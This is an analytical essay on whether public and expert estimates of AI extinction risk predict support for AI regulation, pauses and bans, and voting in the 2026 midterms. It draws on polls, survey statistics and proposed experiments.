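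The Hong Kong study points to a much higher figure. If the percentage and the seven-option scale measured the same belief equally well, their correlation of 0.82 would be the reliability of each. That is probably too high, because people answered both questions in one questionnaire and could keep their answers consistent. A reliability nearer 0.5 than 0.8 seems plausible to me for human extinction, since few people have thought about it, but this is a guess.

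Pollsters could replace the guess by asking the same people again a few weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of answers would estimate the reliability, as long as no large event changed people's views in between. Rethink Priorities paid its June respondents £0.60 each for a survey of about four minutes, so a second round with 700 people would cost about £420 in payments, before the recruitment site's fees. The second round would have to repeat the worry question as well as the percentage question.

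### Whether experts' estimates track their policy views more closely

Experts have had more reason to think about extinction, so their estimates may be less noisy. They also disagree enormously, which gives an estimate more chance to predict something. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it close to zero. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for that probability.)

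Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, and asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ran from "never" to "as fast as possible". Their answers correlated strongly with how seriously they took the risk. For example, respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The average was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it, a large gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

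This is still weak evidence that experts' estimates predict their policy views better than the public's do. Field recorded agreement with statements, so there are no percentages to test. People who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that others overstate the risks, to know less about safety research and to want AGI sooner. The opposite tended to be true of those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. A general outlook on AI could explain all of these answers, much as a general like or dislike of AI might explain the public's. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, which also paid for the survey.

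The heads of AI companies look like a counterexample. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given estimates of roughly 10–25% in interviews while their companies kept developing AI. A commercial motive is an obvious explanation, but the expected-loss rule allows another, because a company that stops alone removes little of the risk if its rivals continue. That would fit with all three men backing a joint slowdown in September 2026, which they could do without changing their estimates.

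The largest survey of AI researchers doesn't settle the question either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) used three wordings of the extinction question and showed each respondent only one, so these questions can't show how consistent an individual expert's percentage is. For the wording that Kestin and Soares adapted, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so experts' percentages are skewed as well.

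Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts and the public the same percentage and policy questions, which is unusual. Voters rated existential harms as more likely than the experts did and also preferred slower AI development, which is consistent with a link between estimates and policy views. But the groups differed in other ways that could explain this. The experts were 32 years old on average, compared with 44 for the voters, and they work on AI themselves.

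Voters who thought one kind of harm was likely tended to think several others were too. Their answers on misuse were linked to their answers on geopolitical conflict, which were linked in turn to their answers on catastrophe. Experts' estimates for different harms were mostly unrelated, apart from a few clusters that also appeared among voters. An expert's extinction percentage may therefore be a better measure of their view of extinction in particular than a voter's, which may reflect more of their view of AI in general.

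The public data would allow a comparison of how well experts' and voters' extinction estimates predict their views on pace, but it could reliably detect only a large difference. With unweighted samples of 118 experts and 396 voters, if the correlation were 0.30 among voters, it would have to be about 0.54 among experts to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

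## How the link differs between rules, slowdowns, pauses and bans, and between parties

When nearly everyone backs a measure, support varies too little for people's extinction estimates to predict it well. Because of this ceiling effect, the link may look weak for safety rules and strong for a pause in the same group of people.

### Why popular measures leave little to predict

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards, which limits the correlation between the two answers to about 0.66. With each answer scored as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the correlation is

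(share giving both answers − product of the two shares) ÷ product of the two standard deviations

If a share *p* of people say yes, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). That gives √(0.73 × 0.27) = 0.444 for concern and √(0.86 × 0.14) = 0.347 for the standards. The share giving both answers can't exceed 0.73, because only 73% were concerned. The highest possible correlation is therefore

(0.73 − 0.73 × 0.86) ÷ (0.444 × 0.347) = 0.102 ÷ 0.154 ≈ 0.66

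Even a correlation of 0.66 would barely improve predictions of who supports the standards. Because 86% of respondents support them, guessing that everyone does would be right 86% of the time. Suppose we also know each person's answer on human survival, and the link is as strong as it can be, so that all the concerned support the standards. Of the 27 people in every 100 who aren't concerned, 13 support the standards and 14 don't, so the best guess for this group is that they don't. That gives 73 + 14 = 87 right guesses in 100, one more than before. With the Public First figures on fear and a pause, the same calculation raises the number of right guesses from 52 to 85 in 100.

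The limit also depends on which respondents the analyst counts as fearful. Quinnipiac's respondents could say they were "very" or "somewhat" concerned, and 38% said "very".

| Answer on policy | Share giving it | Highest correlation with being at least somewhat concerned (73%) | Highest correlation with being very concerned (38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails are at least somewhat important | 91% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
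| Supports independent safety standards | 86% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Slow down or stop development | 77% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Guardrails are very important | 74% | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Stop development until safety can be evaluated | 30% | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The limit is highest when the two shares are about equal, so a measure with little support can have a low limit too. Only 30% wanted to stop development, so most of the 73% must have chosen something else. An analyst who treated everyone concerned as one group would find at best a modest link between fear and support for stopping. On the belief account, a drastic measure should appeal mainly to people with high estimates, but this grouping would combine them with the mildly concerned. Using all four levels of concern would avoid this.

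When nearly everyone supports a proposal, there are also few opponents to compare with supporters. Only 9% of Quinnipiac's 1,202 respondents opposed the standards, so any account of what separates the two groups would depend on about 110 people. Other widely supported proposals have the same problem. For example, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control.

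### Slowing, pausing and banning

Opinion divides more over stricter measures, though how much more depends on the question asked. A CBS News poll from September 2026 found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. Many people evidently fear AI without wanting to stop its development.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September asked whether slowing AI down would be good or bad. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Counting only people with a view would put support at 81% (55 ÷ 68), so high that there would again be little variation to explain. Counting the unsure as non-supporters would leave far more variation, but part of it would reflect whether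 people had an opinion at all.

The strictest proposal drew some of the highest support. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body sets safety rules, and would permanently ban "superintelligent" systems that surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. In September the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed over 1,300 likely voters on the bill, and Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Respondents had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together, so the result can't show whether a high estimate of extinction risk predicts support for one more than for the other.

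The share of voters who want to go that far is probably below 68%, since only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop development. Likely voters differ from adults in general, but the form of the question probably explains more of the gap. Someone whose first choice is a slowdown may say yes to a bill if the only other option is no.

The belief account can explain this. With the earlier invented figures for risk removed and cost, the net benefits for someone with an extinction estimate of *p* are

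- rules: 25*p* − 1
- pause: 30*p* − 6
- ban: 80*p* − 40

At an estimate of 60%, these come to 14 for the rules, 12 for the pause and 8 for the ban. She would support each measure if asked about it separately, but would choose the rules if she could have only one. She would prefer a ban to doing nothing once her estimate passed 50%, but would prefer it to the rules only above 71%. She would never prefer the pause to the rules, because it would remove only slightly more of the risk at six times the cost. So a poll that asks about each measure separately could find a different link between estimates and support for a pause than a poll that asks the same people to choose one.

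Questions that include an objection also produce more disagreement for risk estimates to predict. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), most policy questions asked respondents to choose between an option and the strongest case against it. The tables for that survey, taken in June, show that 59% of respondents favoured government safety testing after reading that it could give officials too much influence over companies and slow American AI. About two-thirds preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review. These majorities are well below Quinnipiac's 86%, although Quinnipiac's question also mentioned that the standards might slow development.

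People may also weigh the risk of falling behind China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation, while 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important. At least half must have agreed with both, so the poll doesn't show which they would give up. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% put safe development first and 23% put staying ahead of the rest of the world first.

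People also differ over what a measure can achieve. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A pause on new models does little about the misuse of models already on sale, so someone in the larger group could have a high extinction estimate and still see little point in a pause. In a Future of Life Institute survey, a majority expected superhuman AI to be developed. Anyone who thinks no law could prevent that has little reason to back a ban, however high their estimate.

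### Support broken down by fear

To test whether the link is stronger for more restrictive measures, we would need each poll to report support for each measure by respondents' level of fear. Pollsters mostly don't publish this. The CBS News (2026) tables for a May poll break answers down by gender, age, ideology, party, race and education, and AIPI's tables use similar categories. Common Dreams gives the Data for Progress results by party, and Quinnipiac's release gives the figures for concern and for standards separately.

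An earlier CBS News survey, reported in *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), did compare policy views by expected harm, though the harm was job loss. Among the 2,500 adults interviewed in March, those who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want it restricted, which fits the belief account. But people who wouldn't let AI handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using AI to analyse intelligence. The risks of an AI taxi have little to do with military intelligence, so general unease about AI seems to explain that result better.

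Quinnipiac could run a similar check on extinction, because it also asked whether people would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 72% would. That is close enough to the 73% concerned about human survival for a strong correlation to be possible. If concern predicted opposition to a local data centre as well as it predicted wanting to stop development, that would favour the worry account, since people can oppose a data centre for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as electricity prices and noise. The test would be imperfect because some people may oppose data centres in the hope of slowing AI.

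The academic surveys suggest that the link is stronger for drastic measures. Elsey and Moss found a clear association for a pause and an uncertain one for a regulator. Bullock and colleagues' risk coefficient was 0.49 for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans, though respondents' habit of agreeing with survey statements may explain part of that difference.

### Parties

Public First's results by 2024 vote, as Blaze Media reports them, are the most detailed party figures on both questions:

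| Answer | Trump voters | Harris voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Significant risk | 17% | 26% | 9 |
| Moderate risk | 27% | 29% | 2 |
| At least a moderate risk | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| Pause development | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| Continue development | 40% | 28% | −12 |
| Don't know | 16% | 13% | −3 |

Harris voters saw more risk and were more supportive of a pause, but the difference in perceived risk can't by itself explain the difference in support. The share of fearful people was 11 percentage points higher among Harris voters, and support for a pause was 14 points higher. If fearful people supported a pause at one rate and everyone else at another, whichever candidate they voted for, those two rates would have to differ by about 127 points. Support would then be 94% among the fearful and −34% among the rest, which is impossible.

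Something besides fear must help explain the 14-point difference in support between the two groups. The national figures allow a gap in support of at most 76 points between fearful people and others, and even with a gap that large, the 11-point difference in fear would account for only about 8 of the 14 points. This calculation is rough because the 11- and 14-point differences each have a sampling error of perhaps five points.

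Trump voters may see a greater downside to pausing. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, which reported Politico's wider results, almost half of them said the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries on AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. They were also more likely than Harris voters to see the warnings of AI company staff as marketing. Trump had rejected the idea of a ban on superintelligence, which may have influenced people who trust him, whatever they thought of the danger.

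Party alone would create only a small link between fear and support for a pause. Suppose fear makes no difference within either party's voters, so that 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters want a pause whether or not they are fearful. If the two groups are the same size, combining them gives 52% support among the fearful and 50% among the rest, a gap of only two points. If Public First's data showed a gap of 20 or 30 points, party couldn't be the reason, and controlling for it would hardly change the result. Among Trump and Harris voters, candidate choice accounts for only about 2% of the variation in support for a pause.

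Other polls also found majorities of both parties on the same side. The Data for Progress bill had the support of 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", but they were not negligible on some of its own questions. For example, 77% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters said the government should focus on safety review rather than on helping companies develop AI quickly.

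On one AIPI question the party gap ran the other way. When the question described testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were in favour. The trust account would predict this with a Republican in the White House, since people should prefer rules from officials they trust. But the evidence is thin, because each party group had about 350 people, which makes a nine-point gap only just larger than sampling noise would produce, and Trump and Harris voters were level on the same question.

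Age is an even clearer example of how group comparisons can mislead. In AIPI's survey, 74% of likely voters aged 65 and over supported a formal safety review for advanced models, compared with 44% of those aged 18 to 34. Yet in YouGov's 2023 survey, younger adults were much more likely to fear the end of the human race. Elsey and Moss compared people of the same age, which avoided the mistake of concluding from such averages that fear reduces support for regulation. Older people may support restrictions for other reasons, such as using AI less or having fewer working years left for it to disrupt.

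### Countries

Public First asked the same questions in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24 reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, while 30% to 40% in each country wanted development to continue. More than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including close to two-thirds in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Canada.

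Support for a pause varies far less between countries than among people within each one. If three of the six countries had been at 45% and three at 51%, nationality would still explain less than half of 1% of the variation in support. With only six averages, all so close together, a small sampling error could also change their order. So even if support were higher in the more fearful countries, that would be almost no evidence about whether the more fearful people within each country were more likely to support a pause.

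In the United Kingdom and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind on AI for safety, but neither has as much of a lead to lose as the United States. According to Digi24, attitudes outside the United States mostly cut across party lines.

In the seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, individuals who saw AI as a risk tended to support regulation more, but China's averages suggest the opposite. Respondents there were the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity, yet their average support for regulation was the highest of the seven countries, at 5.59 on a seven-point scale. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that Chinese respondents rated every proposal in their experiment higher than people elsewhere did. They put this down to how people use rating scales, which makes comparisons of national averages even less reliable.

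### Whether a risk rating predicts the choice of policy

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is more useful for comparing individuals because it measured where each person's view of AI fell between opportunity and risk before they chose between policies.

The risk rating predicted general support for regulation, but not strongly. With country, demographics, trust, knowledge and ideology held constant, people on the risk side of the scale scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point support question than people on the opportunity side. That is about the same as the gap between the most and least educated respondents (0.66) or between people over 65 and those under 35 (0.60). The simple correlation between the risk rating and support was only 0.11, so the rating alone accounted for about 1% of the variation in support.

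One reason is that support for regulation dips in the middle of the risk scale before rising, and a correlation understates a relationship with that shape. People who chose the middle were 0.21 points less supportive of regulation than people who saw AI as an opportunity. Many of them probably had no firm view on either question and chose the middle both times.

The wording of the question may be another reason for the weak link with support for regulation. Agreeing that "AI requires regulation" commits a respondent to very little, and many people who welcome AI can agree with it. In the AIMS data, perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans. The surveys differ too much for a strict comparison, but a ceiling effect would produce a much weaker link for the policy that is vaguest and easiest to support.

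In the experiment, people preferred regulation meant to protect their safety over regulation meant to promote innovation by about 12 percentage points. As Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted, this preference was "substantially larger" among people who saw AI as a risk. So the risk rating did predict policy choices, though it better predicted how much weight people gave safety than who they thought should write the rules.

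The preference for safety was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but 3 in India and about 1 in China, where it wasn't statistically significant. It varied less by use of AI, at 12 points for both the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg split the results by perceived risk only for all three uses combined. A breakdown by use would help distinguish fear of extinction from general dislike of AI, because someone who fears that AI could kill everyone has more reason to insist on safety in weapons than in call centres, while someone who simply dislikes AI might want safety in every use.

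The experiment is less informative about support for a pause or a ban, because every proposal was a form of regulation. On average, people rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale. Respondents who wanted AI development stopped could only choose whichever of two sets of rules they disliked less.

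## Whether extinction estimates predict votes for candidates

Voters can't choose a candidate's AI policy separately from the candidate's party and positions on prices, immigration and much else. So a person's extinction estimate could predict her support for a pause quite well but barely predict her vote. No published poll appears to break down votes in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, or preferences between candidates, by extinction estimate.

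One published table, from Public First, breaks down September answers about AI extinction risk by 2024 vote. If the sample had equal numbers of Trump and Harris voters, the table implies that 54% of those who saw at least a moderate risk had voted for Harris, compared with 42% of the rest. But among people who thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the split was even. Respondents had voted nearly two years before they answered, so their answers can't explain their votes. More likely, party loyalty influenced their answers, or something else influenced both their answers and their votes.

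### Questions about a hypothetical candidate

Pollsters and campaign groups have more often asked how a candidate's position on AI would affect people's votes. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether people would be more likely to support a candidate who was, in its analyst Tim Malloy's paraphrase, "into the guardrails and slow it down a bit" or one who was "more go, go, go". Nearly three-quarters preferred the candidate who backed stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), while Malloy gave the figure as 7 in 10.

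Of the same respondents, 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. If 70% preferred the guardrails candidate, the share of concerned respondents who did so could be anywhere from 59% (if every unconcerned respondent also preferred that candidate) to 96% (if none of them did).

Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI regulation, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. About three-quarters of voters overall, and about three in five Republicans, would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by AI companies or their executives. The article gives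 the two results separately, so it doesn't show whether voters who see AI as a threat to survival are more likely to be put off by this funding.

Even a strong link between those two answers would be hard to interpret. The question was about who funds a candidate, and AI companies have funded opposite positions on regulation, so someone who fears extinction might welcome a candidate funded by a company that wants stricter rules. General dislike of big donors could also explain the result, since about 72% were concerned about spending by AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group, compared with about 85% for AI companies and executives. That explanation would fit the trust account better than the belief account.

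Other groups have drawn strong conclusions from similar questions. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers' organisations, calls AI "a vote-moving issue" in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies, which has argued against blocking state AI laws, concludes in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Americans are willing to vote against candidates over AI. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but a voter could give that answer purely because of jobs.

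### Why such questions overstate the effect

Each of these questions mentions only one issue. A candidate described only as wanting to keep the United States ahead of China might also get strong support, since 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought staying ahead was important. Poll respondents can say yes to both kinds of candidate, but in an election they may have to choose between them.

The phrase "more likely" can also describe very different changes. Suppose a candidate's support for AI safety rules multiplies the odds that a voter will choose her by 1.5. An independent with a 50% chance of voting for her would then have a 60% chance. Someone who was 95% likely to vote for the other party would still be about 93% likely to do so. Both could truthfully tell a pollster that they were more likely to vote for her, as could a supporter who was going to vote for her anyway.

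Party loyalty was strong in November. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Voters who wanted to act on a fear of AI often had no obvious party to choose. In PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, Clara Ence Morse points out that AI, unlike abortion or immigration, does not yet have distinct Republican and Democratic positions. In an October AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

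Counting Democratic and Republican votes nationally could miss a link between extinction estimates and voting. If the candidate who favored stricter AI regulation was a Democrat in one district and a Republican in the next, voters who feared extinction might have backed that candidate in both, and their choices would cancel out in the national count. An analyst would need to know which candidate took the stricter position in each race, and leave out races where the two agreed.

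### How an experiment could isolate one position

A candidate-choice experiment deals with several of these problems. Researchers show each respondent two invented candidates, described by features such as party, age and positions on several issues, and ask which one they would vote for. A computer draws each feature at random, so candidates who want to pause AI are as likely as other candidates to be Democrats or to oppose abortion. If respondents choose the candidates who want a pause more often, the difference must come from the position on AI or from chance.

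This method is called a conjoint experiment. It mainly measures how much, on average, an option's chance of being chosen changes when one version of a feature replaces another, as *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) explains for choices between hiring systems. Having to pick one of two profiles also makes it harder for respondents to give an answer just because it sounds respectable, an advantage that *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) cites for choices between job applicants.

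Political scientists have used the method to study American presidential candidates. *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (2025) reanalyses an experiment that Ono and Burden published in 2019, which did not include AI among its issues. The candidates best suited to Democratic and Republican respondents differed on immigration and abortion but had similar personality traits.

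No published experiment appears to have varied a candidate's position on AI safety. The closest is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where people who saw AI as a risk put more weight on safety when choosing between regulations. Those proposals weren't tied to a candidate or party, so the results can't show whether AI matters enough to change a vote. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 respondents, but they framed AI in terms of jobs and prices.

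Adding an extinction question to a candidate experiment would be cheap. Suppose 1,000 people each chose between eight pairs of candidates, and the computer gave each candidate one of two positions on AI. In about half of the 8,000 pairs, the candidates would hold different positions. If 27% of respondents thought extinction likely, as in The Argument's poll, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between them and everyone else. For example, the candidate who wanted a pause might win 59% of those pairs among the fearful and 54% among the rest. (This treats all the choices as independent, so the true gap needed would be a little larger.)

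The experiment would show that a candidate's position on AI affected people's choices, but not that extinction estimates made the effect larger for some people, because it wouldn't assign those estimates at random. Respondents with higher estimates might also worry more about AI or trust AI companies less, so the researchers would need to measure those attitudes too.

### AI as a voting issue in 2026

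The share of voters who treated AI as an important issue depended heavily on how pollsters asked. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked issues using repeated comparisons between them. Napolitan News Service (2026) had 2,000 registered voters name the most important issue in their own words. After the election, the Republican pollster Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) gives the results of a J.L. Partners poll that also asked about voters' priorities.

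| Source | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, March | Compare 40 issues | AI ranked 30th but was rising fastest |
| Jain, May–June | Name their top two issues | 6% named AI |
| Napolitan News Service, June | Name the most important issue in their own words | No separate category for AI |
| Cygnal, in Mills, after the election | Say what drove their vote | AI came last, at 1% |
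| J.L. Partners, in Yeni Şafak, after the election | Pick an issue | 33% cost of living or the economy; nothing else above 9% |
| CBS News exit poll | Rate data centres as a factor | A major factor for over half |

The last result does not contradict the others, because a voter can count many issues as major factors in their vote but have only one main reason for it. Navigator, a progressive polling project, got results similar to Cygnal's from 3,000 midterm voters. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) puts inflation and the cost of living first, followed by health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran, and does not mention AI among its main findings.

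Cygnal's figure limits how many people can have voted mainly because they feared extinction. If 27 voters in 100 thought extinction likely, and one in 100 voted mainly because of AI, then at most one of those 27 voted mainly because of AI. Some of that 1% may have been thinking of jobs or data centres instead of extinction. In a poll of 1,000 voters, the 1% would be ten people, too few to compare with other voters.

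The only figure relating extinction estimates to issue priorities is still The Argument's. Voters who thought extinction was likely were hardly more apt than others to put AI in their top two issues.

AI may have affected votes despite being a low priority. A voter who cares most about prices may see little difference between the candidates on them and choose based on AI instead. Low priority also doesn't mean that voters were content with the rules. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

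Priorities can also change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls failed to show how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. On this view, fear of extinction could start to affect votes after an accident. That is possible, but an accident would probably also change people's estimates and worry, so we could not use earlier polls to learn which of the two would predict votes afterwards.

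### Opposition to data centres

Opposition to local data centres, an attitude related to AI, predicted voting intentions in an August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults. In the poll, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 48% of these opponents intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with Democratic voting intentions after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

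The 23-point lead is only about 10 points larger than Democrats' national lead in November, which was about 13 points on J.L. Partners' figures. Dislike of Trump could also explain part of the remaining link. He strongly supported data centres, so people who disapproved of him had a reason both to oppose data centres and to vote for Democrats, even compared with people of the same party and ideology who approved of him.

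People rarely gave extinction as a reason for their opposition. When asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. A few people in that last group may have had extinction in mind.

The CBS News exit poll links views on data centres more closely to views on AI. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But as in Elsey and Moss's survey, judgements about harm cover far more than extinction. The result also concerns views on data centres, which are not the same as votes for candidates.

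Campaigners have claimed a larger effect. Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, commissioned a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). That advantage shows which party voters prefer on the issue, but many of them would have preferred that party anyway.

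### Election results and campaign money

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The law professor Nathaniel Persily, whom Mills quotes, sees little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. This is good evidence of opposition in both parties, but only in places where the question was on the ballot. Because the results are for places rather than individual voters, they don't show who feared extinction.

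Races for office are even harder to interpret. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

Donors funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million to oppose pro-regulation candidates in both parties, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. techyes (2026) reports that Public First Action, which supports regulation, had $50 million on hand, including $20 million from Anthropic. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that the super PACs favouring faster development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

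This doesn't show that fearful voters punished the industry's candidates. Super PACs choose which races to enter, and a well-funded candidate can lose because their party is unpopular. J.L. Partners attributes about 10 points of the 15-point national swing toward Democrats to turnout, and only five to people who changed sides. Of Trump's 2024 voters, 35% stayed at home, compared with 22% of Harris's. A candidate with industry money could therefore lose even where few voters had changed their minds.

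AI adoption can be linked to how places vote even when fear of AI is not the cause. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, studied the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024 and found that AI adoption raised the Democratic share of the vote. They attribute this partly to improving local economies, which moved voters to the left, and partly to changes in the make-up of the electorate.

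## Whether changing people's estimates changes their support

People who give high extinction estimates may want a pause because of those estimates, but they may also give high estimates because they already want a pause, or some other attitude may explain both answers. Suppose the correlation between estimates and support is 0.30. If estimates drive support, raising everyone's estimate by one standard deviation should raise support by 0.30 standard deviations. Under either of the other explanations, it would not change support. A survey taken at one time would show the same correlation in all three cases.

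To test whether changing people's estimates of extinction risk changes their support for regulation or a pause, researchers need to show a message to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from a control group, and ask both groups for their estimates and policy views. Asking both questions before and after the message also shows whose answers changed.

If a message raises the average estimate by 10 percentage points and support for a pause by 4, a simple calculation gives

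effect of the estimate on support = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 points of support per point of estimate

This is correct only if the message changes support solely by changing people's estimates, and not by frightening them or arguing outright for a policy.

### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came. Kestin and Soares gave them the same anonymous survey before and after, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them.

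The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

Both answers moved in the same direction, but Kestin and Soares don't report whether the same people moved on both. The number who strongly agreed grew by about 11, and anywhere from none to all of those people could have been among the 29 who raised their estimates.

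The closest evidence comes from comparing people by how much they already knew. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the arguments and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal, but fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts. The groups whose estimates rose most also tended to change their views on the global priority most. That fits the belief account, but it would also happen if a good talk simply changed newcomers' answers more, whatever the question.

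The study had no control group, and its audience had chosen to come. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Those who answered both had just heard the speaker argue his case and could guess which answers he wanted. Calling something a "global priority" also isn't the same as supporting a policy, so even a well-controlled version would not have shown how support for a pause changes.

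### News items that argue for a pause

Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* surveyed 300 Americans in April 2023, before and after they read or watched a news item about the dangers of AI. The share who said AI labs should pause for six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act rose from 22% to 35%.

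Support after the news item was highest, at 54%, among people who saw either a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused or a CNBC segment on the psychologist Gary Marcus's case for a six-month pause. These viewers had just heard an argument for the measure they were asked about, so their support could have risen without any change in their extinction estimates. Each item also had only about 50 viewers or readers, which gives a margin of error of roughly 14 points, and again there was no control group.

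The organisation reported participants' 0-to-10 ratings of the risk in a companion post, *AI X-risk in the News*. The post on the pause doesn't show whether the people whose ratings rose were the same people who began to support a pause.

### Randomised experiments

The closest match to the experiment described above is a master's dissertation from the University of Oxford, which Johanna summarises in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which covers extinction and comparable catastrophes.) Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One article covered only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

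| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating of existential risk, 1 to 7 | Fear article raised it most, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for an FDA-like regulator | All three articles raised it; highest after the hope article, but the differences between articles were not significant |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear article raised it most |

The fear article had a particularly strong effect at the ends of the risk scale. Among its readers, 9% chose 7, "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

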